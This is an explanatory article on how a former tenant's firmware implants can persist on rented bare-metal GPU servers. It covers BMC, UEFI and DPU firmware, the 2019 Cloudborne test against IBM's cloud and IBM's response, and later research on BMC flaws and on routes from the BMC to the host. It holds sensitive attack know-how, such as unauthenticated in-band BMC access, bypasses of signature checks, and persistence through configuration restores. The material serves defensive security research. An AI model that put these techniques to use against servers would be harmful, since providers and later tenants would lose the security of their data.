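# Firmware persistence across tenants of rented bare-metal GPU servers

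## What a bare-metal tenant rents and what the provider keeps

Bare-metal rental is a form of cloud computing in which a customer rents a whole physical server. Most cloud customers instead get a virtual machine, which runs on a hypervisor, software the provider uses to split one server among several customers. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the processors, with no provider hypervisor beneath it. When the customer, or tenant, returns the server, the provider rents it to someone else. *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), a paper by the firmware security company Eclypsium, points out that a single server could pass through dozens of tenants.

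Firmware is software that is stored on a chip in the server or one of its parts and runs before or outside the operating system. A server has many such chips, and wiping its disks leaves most of them unchanged. Code that one tenant leaves in firmware can therefore still run when the next tenant arrives. Such unauthorised code or configuration is called an implant. Whether a tenant can leave an implant depends on which chips the tenant can reach during the lease, and whether the implant survives depends on what the provider does afterwards.

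### Why AI developers take whole machines

Large AI models need more GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, than one server holds. Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* describes clusters of up to 4,096 bare-metal servers with eight GPUs each, 32,768 in all, on a network that reaches GPU memory without involving the main processors. A customer renting at close to this scale uses every GPU in every server. *CoreWeave*, a review of the GPU cloud of that name by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the company prefers bare metal because no customer wants a fraction of a server, so it has no need to split servers between customers.

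CoreWeave's *Bare Metal Servers*, a marketing page, adds that virtualisation often limits performance, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* cites VMware tests in which virtual machines reached 94 to 105 percent of bare-metal speed on the MLPerf benchmarks. VMware sells virtualisation software, and Eclypsium cautions that the results took sophisticated configuration. Two of CoreWeave's competitors, Nebius and Crusoe, also rent out whole GPU servers but run virtual machines on them because, as Nanos and colleagues explain, virtual machines make storage and network isolation easier to manage.

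Security is another reason to rent bare metal. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) tested 25 specialised GPU clouds in depth and, on some of the shared servers, found ways to get out of one customer's environment and into a neighbour's. It reports that the frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters. Renting the whole machine rules out attacks from other customers on the same server at the same time, but it doesn't protect against customers who had the server before.

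### Who controls what

The tenant chooses the operating system, installs the drivers and usually has root access (unrestricted administrator rights). Oracle promises in its *Cloud Compute FAQ* that bare-metal servers "run only the software that you choose". That is a fair description of the operating system and everything above it, but it leaves out the layers below. In *First principles baking security into the cloud*, a post on Oracle's blog, Carne explains that Oracle develops the firmware on its server boards and attaches other hardware that tenants can't see or reach.

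That lower layer includes the UEFI firmware and the baseboard management controller (BMC). UEFI firmware, which many documents still call the BIOS, is the first code the main processor runs at power-on, before it loads an operating system. The BMC is a small, always-on computer on the server board. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control "even when the system is shut down". According to *Lights Out*, Moore's slides on BMC security, a single BMC login gives access to the keyboard, video and mouse, the power switch, the boot media, the serial console and firmware updates.

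Administrators manage BMCs mainly through two protocols, the older IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface) and the newer, web-style Redfish. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out of Band Setup* shows how a provider uses Redfish to switch a server's power on or off, set the boot order, enable or disable Secure Boot, list firmware versions and install new ones.

The route to the BMC matters as much as the protocol. Out-of-band access goes through the BMC's network port and the provider's separate management network. In-band access goes from software on the server itself through an internal channel, such as the KCS (keyboard controller style) interface that IPMI defines. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes a private network link between the host and the BMC, so Redfish can also take an internal route.

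NICo is NVIDIA's software for running fleets of bare-metal servers. According to NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries*, it delivers the operating system image, hands over to the tenant once the machine starts to boot, and runs no agent inside the tenant's system after that. The tenant, or whatever platform runs on top of NICo, is responsible for patching and applications. The provider handles the BMC and UEFI passwords, locks UEFI settings while a tenant has the machine, and monitors the machine's health without relying on reports from the host, according to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*.

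Tenants may still be able to modify firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes two ways for administrators to install it, out-of-band through Redfish or from the host operating system with command-line tools, and on a rented server the tenant administers the host. Some providers deliberately leave the second way open. Oracle's customers asked to be able to change network-card settings and run the firmware versions they had qualified, so the design Carne describes permits changes during the lease and reverses them afterwards. BMC access also varies. In the CoreWeave review, Nanos and colleagues note that some GPU clouds give tenants direct BMC access, while CoreWeave blocks the in-band channels and lets only very large customers reach the BMCs of their own machines, through a guarded route.

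### The parts of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, an example of current hardware, has two Intel Xeon processors with 2 terabytes of memory and eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, according to NVIDIA's specification. Eight network cards connect the GPUs to other servers. Two more cards carry storage and management traffic. These are data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor and operating system. Ten solid-state drives hold the server's operating system and cached data. The BMC sits on a small replaceable module.

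Nearly all of these parts store firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, has 21 entries in its list of component versions, several of which cover more than one chip.

| Part | What it does | Firmware entries in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | Run the UEFI firmware, then the tenant's operating system | UEFI firmware (as "SBIOS") and a root-of-trust chip that guards it |
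| BMC | Controls power, boot, console and updates | BMC firmware and a second root-of-trust chip |
| GPU tray | Holds the GPUs and the switches between them | GPU firmware ("VBIOS"), switches, a management controller, a programmable logic chip, root of trust |
| Network cards | Connect the GPUs to other servers | One entry for the card model |
| DPUs | Carry storage and management traffic; can enforce the provider's network rules | One entry for the card model |
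| Drives | Store the operating system and data | One entry for each of two drive models |
| TPM | Records measurements of boot code and signs them | One entry |
| Supporting parts | Distribute power and connect the boards | Power supplies, PCIe switches, four sets of small logic chips, a 1-gigabit network chip |

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* has a similar list for the previous generations, and that list also includes the signal-boosting chips on the internal links.

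The trusted platform module (TPM) keeps a signed record of what code ran, which someone else can later compare with what should have run. It does not stop bad code from running. A root of trust is the hardware or unchangeable code that all later checks assume is correct. NVIDIA's root-of-trust chips appear in the update list with version numbers, which implies that they can be partly updated, so the part that an owner has to take on faith must be the portion of the chip that no update can alter.

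NVIDIA says its BlueField DPUs have their own Arm processor, operating system and BMC. In NVIDIA's "Zero Trust" arrangement for bare-metal servers, the provider manages the DPU over the out-of-band network, and the DPU appears to the tenant's system as a standard network card. The provider can then enforce its network rules from inside the tenant's server, on a computer the tenant does not control.

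### From standby power to the tenant's operating system

The BMC boots when the power supplies receive current, while the main processors are still off. On the DGX B300, the power button flashes green once a second at this stage, which NVIDIA describes as "Standby (BMC booted)". If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server stays at this stage and only the BMC is available. A DPU can have its own BMC, and according to NVIDIA's boot notes for the BlueField, that BMC also starts when power is supplied. Oracle's servers contain a separate root-of-trust card that powers on before the other components.

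Next, somebody presses the power button or sends a power-on command through the BMC. The light flashes four times a second while the UEFI firmware tests and initialises the hardware. The GPUs probably power up around this point, since according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article, the GPU baseboard on its H100 servers is missing from the BMC's inventory, by design, while the system is off.

The DPU loads its own operating system, usually while the host boots, but NVIDIA's *Sequential DPU and Host Boot Sequence* describes an option in which the DPU holds the host in the UEFI stage until the DPU is ready. The UEFI firmware then works through its list of boot devices, and code chosen by the tenant begins to run only at this stage. A new tenant's operating system image arrives over the network, and afterwards the machine can start from its own drives.

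By this time the BMC, the UEFI firmware and the DPU have all run code from their own storage. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the drives but not that storage. Moore notes that the BMC's firmware, configuration and accounts "sit on flash the host never writes" during a reinstallation. Replacing a disk removes its firmware and data but leaves the BMC's flash chip, a separate part, in place. Nanos and colleagues observe in their 2026 article that reimaging a host does not reflash its DPU, so a provider that recycles the server is "recycling a full Arm computer along with" it.

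Switching a server off and on removes only code that is held solely in memory. Carne sorts a server's chips by what they retain. Read-only memory and fuses never change after manufacture. Working memory and processor registers lose their contents when the power goes. Flash and similar chips keep their contents without power but can be rewritten, and they hold the UEFI, BMC, network-card and GPU firmware. An ordinary restart of the tenant's system may not interrupt the BMC, which keeps running on standby power after the host shuts down. On the DGX B200, administrators have to reset the BMC separately before new BMC firmware takes effect, and for some other chips they have to cut the mains supply.

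### One server, several leases

NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* describes how a server is managed from delivery onwards, and other providers' cycles differ mainly in the details. After technicians rack and cable the machine, NICo finds its BMC over the out-of-band network and takes an inventory. It checks that the expected components are present, runs hardware tests, and brings the UEFI and BMC firmware up to the site's approved versions. It also installs the DPU's operating system and firmware. If the provider has enabled attestation, which is off by default, NICo also checks a signed report of the boot measurements at this stage. The server then joins a pool of available machines.

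When a customer requests a server, NICo takes one from the pool, isolates its network connections from those of other tenants, locks the UEFI settings, disables the in-band channel to the BMC and starts installing the tenant's operating system. NICo does not update firmware during the lease, because it schedules updates only on healthy, unoccupied machines.

When a tenant releases a server, the provider begins reclamation, which prepares it for the next customer. NICo erases the drives, checks that a request to overwrite system memory is set in the firmware, resets the InfiniBand devices and, where the hardware allows, clears the TPM. It revalidates the firmware's integrity and, if the site uses attestation, repeats it. It removes the old tenant's network configuration from the DPU and reports the release as complete only after the DPU confirms that it has left the tenant's networks. The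 server then returns to the pool and can be leased again.

Revalidating firmware is a weaker step than reflashing it, which overwrites the chip's contents with a known image. NICo's published cleanup sequence revalidates firmware, while Oracle routinely reflashes it between customers. A server that has been through "full cleanup" therefore may or may not have had its firmware overwritten.

### Three kinds of leftover

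A tenant can leave behind data, settings or executable firmware, and a provider can remove one but miss another. To test for a vulnerability they named Cloudborne, Eclypsium's researchers rented a server from IBM's cloud, added a BMC account and made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, then returned the server and rented it again. IBM had deleted the account, but the firmware change, the BMC's logs and its root password remained.

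A familiar risk is that the next tenant might read data the last one left, including model weights, training sets and keys on the drives or in system and GPU memory. Providers erase drives and clear memory to prevent this. But Eclypsium found leftover logs on the BMC, which erasing the drives doesn't affect. A new customer could have learned something from those logs about what the previous one had been doing.

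Settings and accounts contain no program, but they can give a former tenant a way back. For example, a former tenant who can still reach the BMC could log in through an extra user account or with a known password that was never changed. The boot order, the Secure Boot setting and the options stored on network cards are other settings of this kind. A provider has to reset them individually or restore a complete configuration. Reinstalling the firmware may not reset them, because an update can preserve the old settings.

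Executable firmware is the kind that acts without anyone logging in. An altered BMC image runs whenever the BMC does, including before the tenant's operating system starts. Altered firmware also undermines the removal of the other two kinds, because a drive's firmware carries out its erasure and the BMC's firmware maintains the BMC's list of accounts. A provider that sends an erase command also relies on that firmware to report whether the erasure succeeded.

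## The 2019 Cloudborne test and IBM's response

In the Cloudborne test, Eclypsium checked whether a customer's change to a server's firmware would survive IBM's reclamation of the server. It published the results on 26 February 2019. Its researchers had first written to IBM in September 2018, so they presumably ran the test before then.

### How the researchers got the same server twice

The servers belonged to SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM bought in 2013 and later merged into IBM Cloud. Eclypsium chose SoftLayer because the logistics were simple and the hardware was easy to get. The researchers then noticed that some of the servers used Supermicro hardware. They knew from earlier work that an attacker could install malicious firmware on Supermicro BMCs, so they could expect to be able to change the firmware, but they didn't know whether IBM would undo the change.

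The researchers also had to get the same machine back. One SoftLayer data centre seemed to have only a few servers of a particular type, so a customer who returned one and ordered again had a good chance of getting the same one. The small pool would matter less to an attacker who only wanted to harm the next customer, because they wouldn't need to rent the server again.

IBM took about 45 minutes to set up the server. The researchers confirmed that its BMC had the newest firmware on Supermicro's site, version 3.72, and recorded the chassis and product serial numbers. They then changed one bit in a copy of the BMC's firmware image and installed the altered image with an update tool. The bit was in a comment in a text file, so the change would let the researchers recognise their version without affecting how the BMC worked. Eclypsium stresses that any customer could have done the same "without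 the need for hacking skills".

A well-protected BMC would have rejected the altered image. Eclypsium explains that IPMI's in-band channels, such as KCS, require no login. The only remaining barrier to altered firmware is a check of the image's cryptographic signature, which should fail if even one bit has changed. On this BMC, that check was either missing or broken, even though the BMC was running the latest firmware.

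The researchers added a BMC user account with administrator rights as a second marker. They released the server, and IBM put it through reclamation. The researchers then ordered more servers from a different customer account until they received one with the chassis serial number they had written down.

### What had changed and what had not

The altered image was still on the BMC, so IBM had not reflashed the BMC during reclamation. IBM also either did not compare the image with a clean copy or did not act on the difference.

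The extra administrator account was gone, so reclamation had changed the BMC's settings but not its firmware. Anyone who checked only the BMC's user list would have thought it was clean.

IBM had also left the BMC's logs and root password as they were.

These results show that a change to BMC firmware could survive IBM's reclamation process, but they don't show an attack on a customer. The flipped bit was in a comment and had no effect, and the researchers never ran a working implant against anyone. However, a BMC that accepts an altered comment would probably accept altered code by the same route. Tech Monitor reported that a new client was using the server when Eclypsium regained access to it, but Eclypsium's own account mentions no other customer. The researchers rented the machine again themselves.

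The test also can't show how common the problem was, because Eclypsium reported on only one server from one provider, which it had picked partly for convenience. Eclypsium still described the weakness as common to many cloud providers. John Loucaides, then its vice president of engineering, argued in ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn’t Limited to IBM* that if IBM could miss the problem, anyone could, and that many smaller providers lack IBM's resources. That is a reasonable guess, and IBM also called the flaw a potential problem for the whole industry, but neither company had tested other providers. By contrast, The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* suspected that large providers already reflashed their servers.

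### From first advisory to publication

Eclypsium published a record of its contacts with IBM:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2018 | Eclypsium sends IBM its first advisory |
| 10 September | IBM's vulnerability team acknowledges it |
| 17 September to 16 October | Eclypsium writes three more times, offering help and asking whether IBM plans to fix the Supermicro servers |
| 18 October | IBM asks Eclypsium to contact IBM Cloud through web forms, and Eclypsium submits the advisory again |
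| 16 November | Eclypsium sends details for IBM Cloud and says it will publish in the week of 3 December; IBM does not reply |
| 17 January 2019 | Eclypsium notifies CERT and ICASI, two bodies that help companies coordinate their responses to security flaws |
| 20 February | Eclypsium sends IBM its final draft |
| 25 February | IBM publishes a security bulletin |
| 26 February | Eclypsium publishes its research |

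IBM's bulletin came 172 days after the first advisory. Nanos and colleagues call 90 days the standard time that researchers give a company before they publish. Eclypsium had originally planned to publish when its 90 days ended in the first week of December, but it waited almost 12 weeks more. It saw no sign of a fix as late as 16 February, so for more than five months after the first warning, IBM may have kept passing servers to new customers without reflashing their BMCs.

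### Low severity or critical?

IBM's security team rated the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component*. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Both companies had a commercial interest in the rating, since IBM was renting out the servers and Eclypsium, as The Register pointed out, sells firmware security products.

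A CVSS score combines ratings of how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. In its published ratings, Eclypsium judged the attack to be simple, requiring local access to the machine but no special privileges and no action by the victim. It rated the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability at the highest level, and judged that the harm extends beyond the BMC to other parts of the system.

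The rating for privileges is debatable, because an attacker using the in-band channel normally needs administrator rights on the server. Eclypsium could answer that every bare-metal customer gets those rights with the rental. If the attack does require high privileges, the CVSS score is 8.2. If it is also complex, perhaps because the attacker can't choose who rents the server next, the score falls to 7.5, which CVSS still classes as "high". Changing the ratings for difficulty alone can't bring the score down to "low". To justify its label on this scale, IBM would have had to show that a successful attack did little damage.

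IBM (2019) gave three reasons in its bulletin for playing down the risk. One was that a BMC's limited processing power and memory make such attacks difficult. Eclypsium agreed that the hardware is modest but replied that the BMC has more privileges than the server it manages. It said a BMC can reach the server's files, memory, keyboard, display and firmware, and can send data to an outside network. Eclypsium's argument is stronger because, although limited memory constrains what an attacker can run on the BMC itself, copying a key or restarting the server from other media takes very little computing power.

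IBM also said it had found no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. That statement is about how often attacks happen, which CVSS base scores don't measure. It is fairly weak evidence, because IBM didn't explain how it had looked and its own reclamation process had let an altered firmware image through.

IBM's best argument was that each client had a private network for its BMCs, separate from those of other clients and of servers waiting to be rented. This would make it harder for an implant to spread from one BMC to another, or for a former tenant to log in remotely after returning a server. It would not stop an implant from attacking the server it was already in. According to Eclypsium, a BMC might also reconfigure the server's network connection to send data out. Not every provider has this protection. In 2026 tests of GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues found open BMC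 networks through which they could see information about other tenants.

An IBM spokesperson later told ITPro Today that the likely impact on clients was low "given the remediation steps we have taken" and the difficulty of an attack. A fix reduces the risk to future customers, but it doesn't change how serious the flaw was before. Eclypsium's case is much stronger on the damage a successful attack could do, though neither side had good evidence of how likely such an attack was.

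### What IBM changed

IBM said in the bulletin that it would reflash every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, erase the BMC's logs, and generate new BMC passwords. These steps deal with each of the leftovers Eclypsium had found.

IBM specified that the reflashing would cover BMCs "already reporting up-to-date firmware". The test server had the newest version before the researchers altered it, so reflashing only outdated BMCs would probably have missed it. The bulletin describes a change to how IBM prepared servers between customers, although SC Media described the remedy as a firmware update that patched the flaw. Nothing in the bulletin suggests that the BMCs had become better at rejecting altered images, so a tenant could presumably still install one during a lease.

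IBM promised to reflash a BMC before the server's next rental, so a customer already using an affected server would have got no benefit until they exchanged it. IBM's bulletin covers only the BMC. Eclypsium had warned that attackers could also put implants in UEFI firmware, drives or network cards, and it advised providers to check firmware at the device level as well. In *'Cloudborne'* (Sheridan, 2019), HD Moore, a security researcher who had studied Supermicro BMCs, said IBM's approach was a good start but incomplete, since malicious firmware could interfere with the reflashing.

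Eclypsium did not confirm that the remedies worked. It wrote in its published timeline that it had seen no changes as of 16 February and had no indication of any before IBM's bulletin came out nine days later. It also said it was relieved that IBM "appears to be mitigating the issue". IBM did not say when it started the reflashing, so the work could have begun during those nine days.

Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to bare-metal hardware in IBM's cloud on the morning of 26 February, despite the reported reflashing. Eclypsium's own timeline does not mention this. If the report is accurate, the reflashing may have failed or IBM may not have reached that server yet, but there is not enough public information to tell which.

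### Earlier warnings

Eclypsium updated its post to credit *BMCArmor*, a paper from a December 2017 cloud computing conference, as closely related research that came out before its own findings. The "BMC" in the title appears to stand for "bare-metal cloud". *BMCArmor* describes how a malicious customer could modify the chips that store a server's firmware and settings, and either ruin the hardware or infect it without anyone noticing.

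The paper's solution is a thin hypervisor that gives the customer direct use of the hardware but blocks access to those chips. In experiments, it protected the hardware and slowed the server only a little. This approach prevents bad changes, whereas IBM's remedy removes them afterwards. The drawback is that the provider again runs its own software beneath the customer's operating system, which bare-metal rental normally avoids.

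Eclypsium also credited Project Cerberus, a design for a hardware root of trust that protects a server's firmware, and a talk at the 2018 ShmooCon security conference on how bare-metal providers should recover servers between customers.

Moore's team had found much the same weakness in 2012 and 2013, when he was chief research officer at the security company Rapid7. He described the work in MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server*, a copy of an Ars Technica article. His team examined whether an attack on a rented server could give permanent access to the hardware, and concluded that it could. Providers had responded to public warnings about BMCs by putting them behind firewalls and changing their passwords. But on Supermicro servers, customers could still create administrator accounts and replace the firmware through the in-band channel.

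In some ways these tests went further than Eclypsium's. Moore's team took full control of a BMC by installing an older firmware version with a known flaw. The BMC held passwords that the provider used on all its servers, and it could reach other customers' BMCs. The team also found that an attacker could alter the firmware so that later updates would not apply.

Rapid7 never published the results, so Moore's account rests on his own recollection. He told Sheridan that the team had felt exposing one provider's insecure process would not benefit the public, and he acknowledged that they had looked at only a few providers. Still, the article reports that a different provider had also failed to detect and reflash modified firmware, which makes IBM's failure look less like an isolated lapse.

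### Tests on GPU clouds since 2019

In the Cloudborne test, researchers marked a server's firmware, returned the server, rented the same machine again and looked for the mark. A search in December 2026 found no published repeat of the whole test on a GPU cloud. Eclypsium still used the 2019 work as its example in a later post on bare-metal security for AI.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Cloudborne test is *Metal-as-a-Disservice* (Demirkapi, 2025), a talk about bare-metal clouds for machine-learning customers, given at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025. According to its abstract, the talk covers real-world examples of persistent firmware implants, hijacked server setup and intercepted network data. The abstract does not mention returning a server and renting it again. According to a machine-written summary, Demirkapi rented GPU servers and demonstrated backdoors that survived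 a reinstallation of the operating system. That would confirm that an implant can outlast a disk wipe on this kind of hardware, but not that it could survive a provider's reclamation, which may include reflashing.

Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters between April and July 2026 but report no such test either. They list a lack of automated firmware and operating system setup among the common design failures, and explain that it leads providers to pass machines from one tenant to the next without setting them up from scratch. A change like Eclypsium's would survive in those conditions, but nobody has published a figure for how many GPU clouds would allow this.

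## Where a former tenant's code can remain

The Cloudborne test covered only the BMC's firmware. The server's other parts differ in how well they resist tampering by a tenant and in what an implant in them could do.

A tenant with root access can usually send data to all of these parts, so the main defence is a check on what each part will accept. The manufacturer signs its firmware with a private key, and the part uses the matching public key to confirm that the image came from the manufacturer and hasn't changed. A checksum such as CRC32 catches accidental damage but is much weaker protection against tampering, because anyone who alters an image can calculate a new checksum to match. A part that checks signatures only during updates will keep running altered code that got into its storage some other way.

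### Why the BMC's in-band channel has no login

Over the network, a BMC requires a username and password, then opens a session with that user's privileges. The in-band KCS channel has no sessions, so the command handler in OpenBMC, an open-source operating system for BMCs, has no user whose privileges it can check. Moore found that the handler treats every in-band command as an administrator's. Someone with root access on the host can therefore create BMC accounts, change passwords and install firmware without knowing any BMC password.

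An administrator who has lost the BMC password can reset it from the host, which is reasonable when one organisation owns the server and also runs its operating system. In bare-metal rental, the customer has root access and can use the same channel to take control of the BMC, which the provider will go on using. OpenBMC has an optional filter that limits which commands the BMC accepts from the host over this channel, and Lenovo lets owners lower the channel's privilege level.

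The host can also reach the BMC by internal routes other than KCS. HPE's BMC, called iLO, has its own channel to the host and automatically logs in any program that runs there as root. The AST2400 and AST2500, widely used BMC chips made by ASPEED, contain four hardware bridges through which the host can read and write all of the BMC's memory and reach the controller for its flash storage. These bridges bypass the BMC's software, so a signature check in that software doesn't help. The problem, known as Pantsdown, has been public since January 2019. Firmware can switch the bridges off, but Moore notes that affected parts shipped for years after the disclosure.

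### Moore's 2026 study of BMC firmware

Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors of BMCs and similar remote-management equipment. Using standard unpacking tools and no secret keys, he extracted a complete file system for 33 of the 40 vendors. He then decompiled the programs (turned their machine code back into readable code) and looked for flaws. He tried to reproduce the flaws in emulators and on nine physical servers.

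Language models did much of this work in a loop that ran unattended for weeks. Over one month they processed 38 billion tokens (units of text). Half of the tokens went to large-scale measurement, 6 percent to developing exploits and 5 percent to unpacking and analysing firmware. Moore also gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware and tracked twelve suspected problems in it. All eight models reported the same six, but only one model reported each of the two hardest to find, so a search with a single model could easily have missed them.

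The models also produced many false leads. The audits raised 620 leads, and Moore's records include 396 write-ups of failed experiments. He gives five examples of suspected flaws that turned out not to be real. Three had reached a draft advisory, and two had gone to a vendor.

Moore confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors and rated nine as critical and 14 as high. Dell and the Chinese server maker H3C had 12 findings each, Supermicro nine and HPE eight. Some findings concern other equipment, such as Lantronix's devices for remote console access. He drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. On 15 September 2026 runZero, the company behind Moore's study, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI that let attackers bypass the login or raise their privileges. Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C all use OpenBMC in some products.

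Several vendors made the same mistakes independently. In three separate codebases, the BMC negotiated encryption and integrity checks with the user and then accepted packets that had neither. Other products contained fixed keys that were identical on every unit. On one Huawei system, a default key for the monitoring protocol SNMP gives full administrator rights, and resetting the password leaves the key in place. A former tenant who knew that key and could reach the BMC's network could still use it after the provider had changed every password.

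Most of the 123 findings require a valid login, which normally makes a flaw less serious. The login requirement offers less protection here, because a tenant with an open in-band channel already has administrator rights or can create an account that has them.

Moore also measured how many devices an outsider could take over. He scanned the public internet and compared the results with a sample of devices on companies' internal networks.

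| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easy to exploit without a password, using flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, with the new findings | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Disclose a password hash before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The hash in the last row is a scrambled form of the password. An attacker who has it can try to guess the password offline without triggering a lockout. The IPMI standard requires BMCs to send the hash, so vendors can't fix this without departing from the standard. The internet figures are probably too low for real equipment, because about a fifth of the hosts that answered were decoys and Moore left them in the total.

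The internal figures are more relevant to rented servers, because providers also keep BMCs on private networks. They suggest that an implant on one BMC could often take over others if the provider's network let it reach them. But the sample came from company inventories, and Moore doesn't report separate figures for GPU clouds.

### How signature checks on updates have failed

An open in-band channel would be much less dangerous if BMCs reliably rejected altered firmware. The BMC in the Cloudborne test accepted an image with one changed bit, and Moore, who doesn't name the vendors, found several other ways for firmware checks to fail. One vendor's update process appeared to have only a CRC32 checksum. Another used a proper signature but read the public key from a file that users could replace, so an attacker could supply both the image and the key used to verify it. A third had a memory overflow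 in the checking code, which a malformed image could trigger before the check finished.

This has been hard to repair in Supermicro's BMCs. NVIDIA's researchers found a flaw in how the BMCs validated firmware images, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. In September 2025 the firmware security company Binarly reported a way around the fix and a second flaw of the same kind. In both cases, the BMC used a table inside the image to determine which parts to check. Without breaking the cryptography, an attacker could alter the table so that the check covered genuine Supermicro code while the BMC stored and ran something else. According to Binarly, the second flaw also let attackers bypass the BMC's hardware root of trust, which is supposed to detect altered firmware at start-up.

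An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use either flaw. Binarly showed that altered firmware could pass the check on Supermicro hardware. It did not test a server rented from a cloud, so its work does not show whether the firmware would survive a particular provider's reclamation process.

### Persistence without changing the firmware image

Moore's most important finding for rented servers is that code can persist on some BMCs without altered firmware. Many BMCs let an administrator save the configuration to an archive and restore it later. On one vendor's products, restoring an archive could place a file where the BMC runs it as root at every start. The archive was unsigned, and the BMC calculated its CRC32 checksum but ignored the result. The vendor had wrapped the contents in several layers of encoding, which only slowed down someone trying to work out the format.

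Code that arrives this way stays on the BMC without changing the vendor's firmware image, so a provider that compared the image with a clean copy would find no difference. Reinstalling the image could also leave the code in place if the provider preserved the settings, as update tools often do. Moore also reports that a reset doesn't clear the code. Overwriting the entire flash chip, including the configuration area, should remove it, although he doesn't describe testing that.

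He demonstrated the technique on about four generations of the product and rated it only medium severity, probably because it needs an administrator account. That rating is likely too low for a bare-metal provider, since a tenant may have such an account and the technique defeats the check that providers would most naturally use.

### From the BMC to the host

The greatest danger from a BMC implant is that it could take over the host, where the next tenant keeps model weights. Many ordinary features that vendors build into BMCs make this possible. Moore catalogued 1,498 entries for IPMI commands that affect the host, from 19 vendors. Of these, 252 give access to the processor's internals, host memory or the UEFI flash, and 405 change UEFI settings, boot order or similar configuration. Another 460 control functions such as the console, virtual disks and power. Dell's BMC also presents small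 virtual disks to the host during start-up. The main processor runs code from these disks before the operating system loads, so a compromised BMC could supply different code.

The clearest public test of these routes is NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In 2023, according to Moore's history of the field, NVIDIA's offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. Without source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt without a valid password. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them, and it lacked several standard protections against memory attacks.

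The team then used the BMC's remote console to change the host's boot settings and get into its operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which makes UEFI firmware refuse unsigned boot software, was off on that machine. But the team also found that it could turn Secure Boot off from the BMC, which could write directly to the flash chip that holds the host's UEFI firmware and settings. NVIDIA says this was "tested and confirmed". AMI issued patches, but servers without them would still be vulnerable.

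Direct access to the host's memory is harder. HPE's iLO 4 firmware already exposes a 16-megabyte window of host memory to the BMC, and researchers used it in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a locked machine. Other researchers reached host memory from Dell's BMC that year. Moore found more obstacles on Supermicro boards. The host can block such access with its IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, and one newer board was even harder.

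Moore divides a full attack into five stages: opening a session without a login, raising a limited account to administrator, going from administrator to root on the BMC, altering the firmware, and reaching the host. He used these stages to compare HPE's iLO 4, three generations of Supermicro board (X11, H13 and X14), NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, H3C's HDM3 and Dell's iDRAC 10. He concluded that combinations of flaws lead to administrator or root access, but that altering the firmware is difficult and reaching the host is more so.

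The strength of the evidence varies by product. The nine physical servers covered five models from two vendors, but the seven products come from five companies, so Moore must have used other methods for at least three of them. On a real iLO 4, he ran code without logging in and recovered the factory administrator password. He could also read that password as root on the host. This puts later tenants at risk even without an implant, because a provider that restores factory settings may bring the old password back. On the Supermicro X11, he read the BMC's memory through an administrator account. For Dell's iDRAC 10, he ran the software in an emulator that reproduced about 90 percent of the hardware. He also used emulation to find two login bypasses in firmware from four vendors.

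His results therefore support a strong claim about control of the BMC and a weaker one about the host. They don't show that an attacker without a login could reach host memory on every product in the list. None of the tests involved returning a server to a cloud and waiting for the next customer.

### UEFI firmware and its settings

UEFI firmware sits on a separate flash chip. A tenant with root access to the host can start an official update and change many of the settings on the chip, such as the boot order. The tenant should not be able to change the firmware's code directly, because the firmware locks that area of the chip before the operating system starts, and official updates need the vendor's signature. Attackers have exploited mistakes in this lock. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, an implant that attackers had written into the UEFI flash of PCs from within Windows.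 NVIDIA's team showed that attackers can also bypass the lock through the BMC on some servers.

An implant here can change whatever loads next. It could reach all of host memory. By altering the operating system or its drivers, it could probably reach the data in GPU memory too.

A flaw that became public in October 2026 gives attackers another way to run code at this stage. It affects EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, disclosed the flaw in an advisory dated 22 October and rated it 9.5 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI found it in May and Anthropic's found it independently in September. The companies had planned to keep it secret until January. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet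 Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that AMI had already publicly posted a description and a fix.

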